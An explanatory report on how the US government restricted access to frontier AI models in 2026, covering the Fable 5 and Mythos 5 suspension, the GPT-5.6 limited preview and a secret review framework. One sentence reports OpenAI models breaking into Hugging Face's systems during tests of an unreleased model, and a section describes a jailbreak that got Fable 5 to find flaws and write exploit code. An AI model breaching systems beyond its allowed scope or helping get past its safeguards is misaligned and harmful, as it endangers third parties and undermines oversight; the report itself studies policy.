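# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models: equal access, withholding and nationalisation

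## What is being restricted, and what are the choices?

Governments restrict access to frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems, by influencing who may use them and from what date. Until recently, the companies that built these systems made such decisions largely alone. The US government began to take part in 2026. In June it used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and it asked OpenAI to release its next model to a small group of customers first. A government can let every company have a model on the same terms, choose who gets it first, keep it off the market, or take it into public ownership. People disagree sharply about which option is best, and much of the disagreement stems from how a model reaches its users and what it can do once they have it.

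### Frontier models, closed and open

A general-purpose AI model is software trained on very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 100 experts helped to guide. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls this a moving benchmark, since a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese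 companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Training leaves the developer with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A government's options for controlling a model depend mostly on who has a copy of its weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access to the model as a service. A person types into an app, or a customer's software sends a request through a programming interface; the model runs in a data centre and only the answer is sent back. Because every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, the developer can watch for abuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or cut users off. A government that wants to interrupt access has to deal with only one company. In June Anthropic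 told its customers that it was suspending Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It later restored both.

Such a suspension has limits. Users keep whatever the model has already produced, including any list of security flaws. Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

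An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. (It need not be "open source", a stricter term that usually implies the training code and a permissive licence as well.) The developer cannot cut off access once the weights are published, so the decisive time for any restriction is before publication. A government could press a website to delete the file, which would deter casual users but leave copies on private disks. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

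In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models at less than a year. The gap has been narrower on some dangerous skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test by OpenAI in which its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A capability that a government holds back in a closed model may well appear within a year or so in an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released. The US review plan nonetheless exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

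### The stages of a release

A closed frontier model can pass through four stages on its way to the public. No law fixes the order, and developers sometimes skip a stage.

The first stage is internal use, when the developer's staff run a model before releasing it or without releasing it at all. Anthropic, for example, spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software before announcing the model in April 2026. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order does not limit what a company does with its own model in-house.

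Government testing is the second stage. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can give federal agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency their major new models before and after public release.

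The next group is the trusted partners, organisations that may use a covered frontier model before general availability. The order provides for the developer and the government to select them together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

General availability is the stage at which any paying customer in a supported country can use the model. In principle, the developer decides when it begins. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States still has de facto licensing, meaning that release needs government approval in practice though no law requires it.

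Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it then opened a preview on June 26, 2026, to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

A government can also step in after a model is generally available, and it can treat the last two stages separately. Late in June, the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for selected security teams, while Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

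### One skill, two uses

Officials singled out these models because of a dual-use capability, a skill that is useful for both defence and attack. Governments have long dealt with this problem in physical goods. The Congressional Research Service compares the new review with the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.

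The skill at issue in 2026 was finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described how Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment and has a reputation for being unusually secure. Anyone who knew of the flaw could remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. To repair such a flaw, an engineer has to locate the faulty code, work out what input sets it off, and trigger it to confirm the diagnosis. An attacker needs the same location and input, but then sends the input to somebody else's machine instead of correcting the code.

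Developers may be unable to make a model better at patching software without also making it better at exploiting it. Anthropic's security researchers say they never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to exploit software, and they attribute its gains in both skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In a test with roughly 7,000 entry points into software projects, the company's previous best model never got past a partial result, whereas Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets.

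The two uses do not always advance at the same speed. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its three new models, better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out a complete attack. But after finding a flaw, defenders must still write a patch, test it and get people to install it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows defenders in critical sectors, but not attackers.

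Developers try to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones with safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests. These safeguards make mistakes because a defender's first questions can look just like an attacker's, so there is interest in sorting users as well as requests. Anthropic now does both with a single model. All users can have it with strong safeguards under the name Fable, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it under the name Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

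### Four options and one imagined model

Suppose a Californian company finishes a closed model called Heron, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws.

Equal access means that every company can obtain Heron at the same time and under the same published conditions. Those conditions could include a high price, identity checks and blocks on certain requests. A developer can offer equal access to a closed model without publishing its weights.

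Under selective access, chosen recipients get Heron before, or instead of, everyone else. The developer, the government or both may choose them. Anthropic chose the recipients when Project Glasswing began in April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and had no plan to make that model generally available. Four months later, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company described the aim as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available.

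Withholding keeps Heron from all outside users, whether the developer decides this or a government orders it. The developer can still use Heron internally, for example to write code and help build the next model.

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership or full control of the company or its models. This determines who makes decisions about Heron, but not who may use it; a state owner could offer the model to everyone or restrict it to a military laboratory. Writers also use the term "soft nationalisation" for growing state control over a company that remains privately owned.

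| Who wants to use Heron? | Equal access | Selective access | Withholding | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own engineers | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | Yes, under state control |
| A large US bank on the list of recipients | Yes | Yes, early | No | If the state allows it |
| A twelve-person software firm that is not on the list | Yes, on the same day as the bank | Later or never | No | If the state allows it |
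| A hospital in Germany | Yes, if the conditions admit foreign users | Only if chosen, or later | No | If the state allows it |
| A criminal group | Can try to open an account and get past the safeguards | Must get in through a recipient, or wait | Must steal the weights | Depends on whom the state admits |

The options can follow one another. Heron might spend a month in government testing and six weeks with trusted partners, then go on sale to everyone. If the company published Heron's weights instead, anyone listed in the table with enough computing power could use it from that day, and no later decision could reverse that.

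### How to judge the options

One test of each option is whether it keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would do harm with them. The answer depends on whom a restriction delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a rate at which it obtains an adequate substitute while a model is restricted, for instance by stealing weights or using a comparable foreign release. The rate is λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for ordinary defenders. If the rates are constant, the average wait is 1/λ, and restriction gives the adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43, a difference of some four and a half months. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also includes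 opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes to such a capability. Restriction delays them most, and counting them can reverse the conclusion that restriction favours attackers.

Access restrictions can affect competition among companies that use AI models and among those that build them. The bank JPMorganChase was one of Glasswing's launch partners, while rival banks outside the programme had to do without the tool. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one developer's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested.

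That hypothetical belongs just as much under limits on state and corporate power. The same authors imagine an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. They offer no evidence that either thing has happened, but use the examples to argue that secret rules would make such favours hard to detect. Private discretion raises a similar difficulty, because a developer that picks its own recipients has power over whole industries without answering to voters. A provider of closed models may also see what its customers type. The test is who decides, by what published rule, and who can overturn the decision.

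Delaying access slows useful adoption even when it prevents harm, so the speed of useful adoption counts separately. OpenAI complained that the process it had agreed to for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but Bengio and colleagues, who had no product to launch, also warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security. Small defenders may have the most to lose. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need easier access to cybersecurity tools.

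Finally, an option's feasibility depends on whether a government has the legal authority, staff and money to carry it out, and on whether companies will cooperate. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers could decline to take part in the voluntary review, that the criteria could be too narrow, or that the testing period could be too short to reveal the risks. Gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would also give hackers a new target. The order provided no new money. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, but the department had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget.

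## How did the US government come to hold back two companies' models in June 2026?

The Treasury's involvement began eight weeks before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to Treasury headquarters and warned them about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had proved very good at finding software flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on anonymous sources for its account of the meeting. But Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

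### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, the model's maker, at the time. The company had refused to drop contract terms that limited the military's use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A federal judge later found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). By mid-April the White House was still negotiating to use Mythos Preview inside the government despite the dispute, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite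 blacklist* (2026).

Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which some 50 organisations were already using through Project Glasswing. The White House opposed the plan, the Wall Street Journal reported on April 29, citing people familiar with the matter. An unnamed administration official told Bloomberg the same thing. *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP summary published by The Star, lists two reasons. The White House was concerned about security, and it feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use of the model. The second reason concerns the government's priority as a customer more than public safety.

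Anthropic replied on the record that "Compute is not a constraint" and said it was discussing additional recipients with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The security worry was harder to dismiss, because that same week the company was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos without authorisation. But on June 2, Anthropic gave access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, more than twice the number it had proposed in April. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

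By then Mythos had changed the administration's policy as well. Trump took office promising to free AI companies from government constraints, and he revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* recounts that in early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models, and that the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Infighting over how strict the vetting should be then held up the executive order for weeks. Trump signed it on the day of Anthropic's expansion, and it gave agencies until August to work out a testing process. Anthropic launched its next models a week later, when no such process existed.

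### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. As with their later versions, the two were the same model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests.

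At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence to export something. Lutnick named both models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either one to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. The requirement therefore applied to foreign engineers in Anthropic's Californian offices as well as to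 a bank in Paris.

The order did not bar Americans from using the two models, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers that day and left its other models running. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that many requests reach a model through a customer's internal tools, autonomous agents and automated workflows. A foreign employee of an American company could set off such a request without logging in to Anthropic's service.

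Lutnick's letter cited the laws he was relying on but gave no factual reason for the restriction. Anthropic said officials had given it verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration also alleges that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

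Anthropic argued that the finding was trivial. The filters on Fable 5 are small AI systems called classifiers, and Anthropic sets them to block many probably harmless requests as a margin around the dangerous ones. In the company's view, the Amazon technique only got requests in this margin past the filters. Anthropic's engineers also gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it.

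Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result. But an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, took a similar view of the Amazon finding. She told the Wall Street Journal that such information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

Even a minor jailbreak could also worry an official because only safeguards separated Fable 5, which anyone could use, from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Someone who found a broad enough way around those safeguards would have had Mythos 5's capabilities. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) doubts much of the directive's legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Whether the directive was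 proportionate therefore depends on whether officials should judge a jailbreak by what it has produced so far or by the most that the underlying model could do. AI companies had no agreed scale for judging jailbreaks, so after the episode Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it.

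### How access came back

Lutnick relented in two steps. In a letter dated June 26, he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could choose who received it, which was impossible for a product on general sale.

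Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Fable 5 passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office for AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the old safeguards, even though the department had acted because of a weakness in them.

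On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. In return, the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW summarised. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put the standoff at 18 days.

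Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which extended work it was already doing. It promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, lend them technical staff during testing, and notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks. It also offered computing power for the government's own tests and research.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Within days some users complained that it performed worse, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government's influence over Mythos 5 seems to have continued after the licence requirement ended. When Anthropic announced that the controls were gone, it said it was still coordinating with officials to give its other Glasswing partners at home and abroad access to the model.

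### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 during the suspension. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a small set of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on June 25, citing a single unnamed source. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model the day before with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

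The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's published results partly support this. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In trials on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

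OpenAI confirmed the government's request when it opened the preview on June 26. Altman posted on X that this was "Bad news" and that the company had planned an open launch for that day. He had told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI accepted it as the quickest way to broad release while the government worked out a repeatable process.

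It is uncertain whether the government could veto OpenAI's partners or was just notified of them. OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. The Information reported that the administration had to approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The criteria for such approval were unclear.

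CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On July 7 an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to release it, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to an updated Axios story, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

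OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). On launch day Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent. Both accounts can be true, because no law required permission but OpenAI still waited until officials were satisfied.

### An order and a request

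| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement, with civil and criminal penalties | Asked for a limited preview |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who went without | At first every user; from June 26 everyone except approved users of Mythos 5 | Everyone outside the preview group |
| Time until general release or return | 19 days for Fable 5 (June 12 to July 1) | 13 days (June 26 to July 9) |
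| Effect on customers | Lost tools they were already using | Waited for a new tool |

The delays differed in length by less than a week, but Anthropic's customers faced much more disruption than OpenAI's. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find and redirect every call to the model, including calls from software that had switched to the newest model automatically. The suspension frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On June 23 one customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the directive. OpenAI's customers had no comparable emergency because they could still use GPT-5.5.

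The contrast between an order and a request is weaker if OpenAI feared that it would receive an order too. The Center for American Progress argues that it did, calling the directive an implicit threat to every later frontier model and saying OpenAI certainly took note. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI agreed to the limits while Fable 5 was still offline. But the think tank gives no evidence of an explicit threat, and Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12. OpenAI may have been both willing to cooperate and aware of the possible consequences of refusing.

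### Critics, defenders and the question of motive

The day after the directive, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised it in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026). He objected that the public had learned of the decision from Anthropic, not the government, that no company could have foreseen it, and that its legal authority was doubtful. He also argued that the government should treat similar cases alike, and that other developers offered models with advanced cyber capabilities. There is some evidence for this last point. By early May, according to Axios, GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Mythos, and it stayed on the market throughout.

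On June 18 a group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department asking for more information about what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Less than two weeks after that decision, Lutnick was insisting that all relevant parts of the government test and approve OpenAI's model.

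The intelligence firm RANE criticised the restrictions, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

The administration's supporters mostly defended the result and said little about the procedure. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pointed on X to the models' advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' source on GPT-5.6 denied that the administration had suddenly become more heavy-handed and said officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that capable. Some critics partly agreed. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law, and complained that this action had not followed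 one.

The Brennan Center noted the suspicion that Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon had played a part, which allies of the administration denied. No public document shows whether it did. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against the suspicion, because OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Defense Department during the feud and still had to delay its launch. Officials treated OpenAI more gently, but they had less need of an order in its case because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and the company agreed to wait.

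## How does the US government now review models and choose early recipients?

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 before officials had finished writing the review procedure that Executive Order 14409 called for. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, but the White House kept it private. Outsiders have to reconstruct the process from the public text of the order and from what participants have told reporters.

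### What the order provides

The order, as published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA is a military intelligence service that specialises in communications and computer systems, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, whose specialists tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, has only a consulting role.

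These bodies must build a classified set of tests, or benchmark, to measure models' cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its own model scored. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

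The same agencies must design the voluntary framework with developers. Under the order's text, the government gets up to 30 days of access before the trusted partners receive the model, though some press accounts describe this period as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model before the public does.

The developer and the government choose those partners together, but the order sets no criteria and provides no way to apply or appeal. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that officials left out could not sue based on the order alone.

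The clause that rules out mandatory licensing covers only the order's section on frontier models, and another provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it required Anthropic to get an export licence.

The government also wants these models for its own use. On June 5 Trump signed a separate memorandum that, according to a Congressional Research Service summary, directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA, which helps judge how dangerous a model is, is therefore also likely to use it.

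### A rulebook that few companies have seen

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In early August, White House staff went through the text with a larger group of companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. A month later, the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

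The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which the administration chose to keep private. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn which skills officials consider most dangerous. The case is much weaker for procedural rules, such as whom a developer should contact or how long the partner stage may last. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country cannot regulate such an important technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

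### Following Heron through the review

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imagined Californian model, decides to take part. The middle column of this table combines the order's text with participants' accounts in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

| Step | What outsiders know | What is secret or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether Heron is covered | A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks | The benchmark and threshold are secret; "state of the art" has no clear definition |
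| The developer hands Heron over | Officials get up to 30 days; Heron sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs | The full security and confidentiality terms are secret |
| Officials examine Heron | Officials from several offices take part | Nobody has published who decides or what result would satisfy them |
| Trusted partners get Heron | The order provides for the developer and the government to choose them together | The list and the criteria are secret |
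| Heron goes on general sale | The order requires no permission | The order sets no end to the partner stage |

Heron's developer would have a problem before the review began, because it could not run the classified benchmark itself. One source told Axios in September that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". Companies were also still unsure how to approach the government. Heron is an obvious case, but a developer slightly behind the leaders could only guess whether its model was covered.

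Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers can test a finished model as customers would get it, including the safeguards, but the developer may hear a serious objection only after it has planned its launch.

Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal use, which the order does not, and Heron's engineers could lose some or all use of their own model for up to a month.

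Such a limit would serve safety, because a model can do damage before its release. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to tests involving an unreleased model. If Heron did something similar during testing, its developer would have no process under the framework for reporting the incident publicly, according to Axios. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

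The Congressional Research Service expects that developers who take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This information is among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, but Heron's developer would have to see the private framework to know how strong they are.

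The length of the whole process is hard to predict. If officials used all 30 days and trusted partners then had exclusive access to Heron for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, other customers would get it 43 days after the developer handed it over. But the order would also allow the partner stage to last three months.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

Until this summer, developers generally chose their own early customers, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing and OpenAI did for Daybreak, a similar scheme for its cybersecurity model. On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over these decisions (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The story relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future launches.

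CNBC also reported, citing a source, that a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. The administration had launched Gold Eagle that week to help companies find and fix software flaws. The order had asked for a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws so that they do not interfere with one another, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. It gave the clearinghouse no part in selecting recipients. The two jobs could easily overlap, since an official who coordinates the searches will have views on which companies need the best model for them, but the public text does not confirm the source's account.

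Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* also reported the story, but both relied on CNBC, so neither independently confirms it. In June, Lutnick kept control of the list of Mythos 5 recipients and officials reportedly approved OpenAI's customers, which is better evidence.

The White House disputed CNBC's account and repeated what it had said about GPT-5.6, that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. That presumably includes choosing partners. If the White House is right, the system still works as the order describes, with officials as collaborators. If CNBC's sources are right, the developer can propose partners but the government makes the final decision.

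The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that a place on the list might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". There were no public criteria for applicants, and it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and Britain did not reply.

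Small American organisations are in a similar position. The order tells CISA to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", but it does not explain how a rural hospital would get a place on the list.

### Secrecy as an advantage for large developers

Reports differ on which companies have seen the framework. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the White House meeting on August 4 alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. These accounts are compatible if a few small firms attended and most were not invited.

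In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. This is plausible because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a chance to shape rules that will apply to their future rivals. They also know roughly what reviewers want, so they can prepare the right tests and safeguards while a model is still in training. A smaller company that reached the frontier next year might have to learn this after finishing its model, which would delay the release.

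Nolan found that some open-weight developers did not know whether they could submit a model at all, and feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. But their exemption spares them a delay of up to a month, and some observers think it will help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

Most small developers are far from the frontier, so they would have nothing to submit. No one has yet shown that a developer lost customers because of the framework. The complaint is most convincing for a company whose closed model is close to the threshold, because the company may soon need to follow rules that its larger competitors have read.

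### Licensing or voluntary cooperation?

Critics called the system de facto licensing before the framework existed. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really created a preapproval regime, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Three days later, Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) said OpenAI's delay showed that Anthropic was not a special case. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the system de facto licensing and predicted something more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's AI policy. Thierer objects to heavy regulation, whereas the progressive Center for American Progress wants Congress to regulate frontier models without leaving the president in sole control of them.

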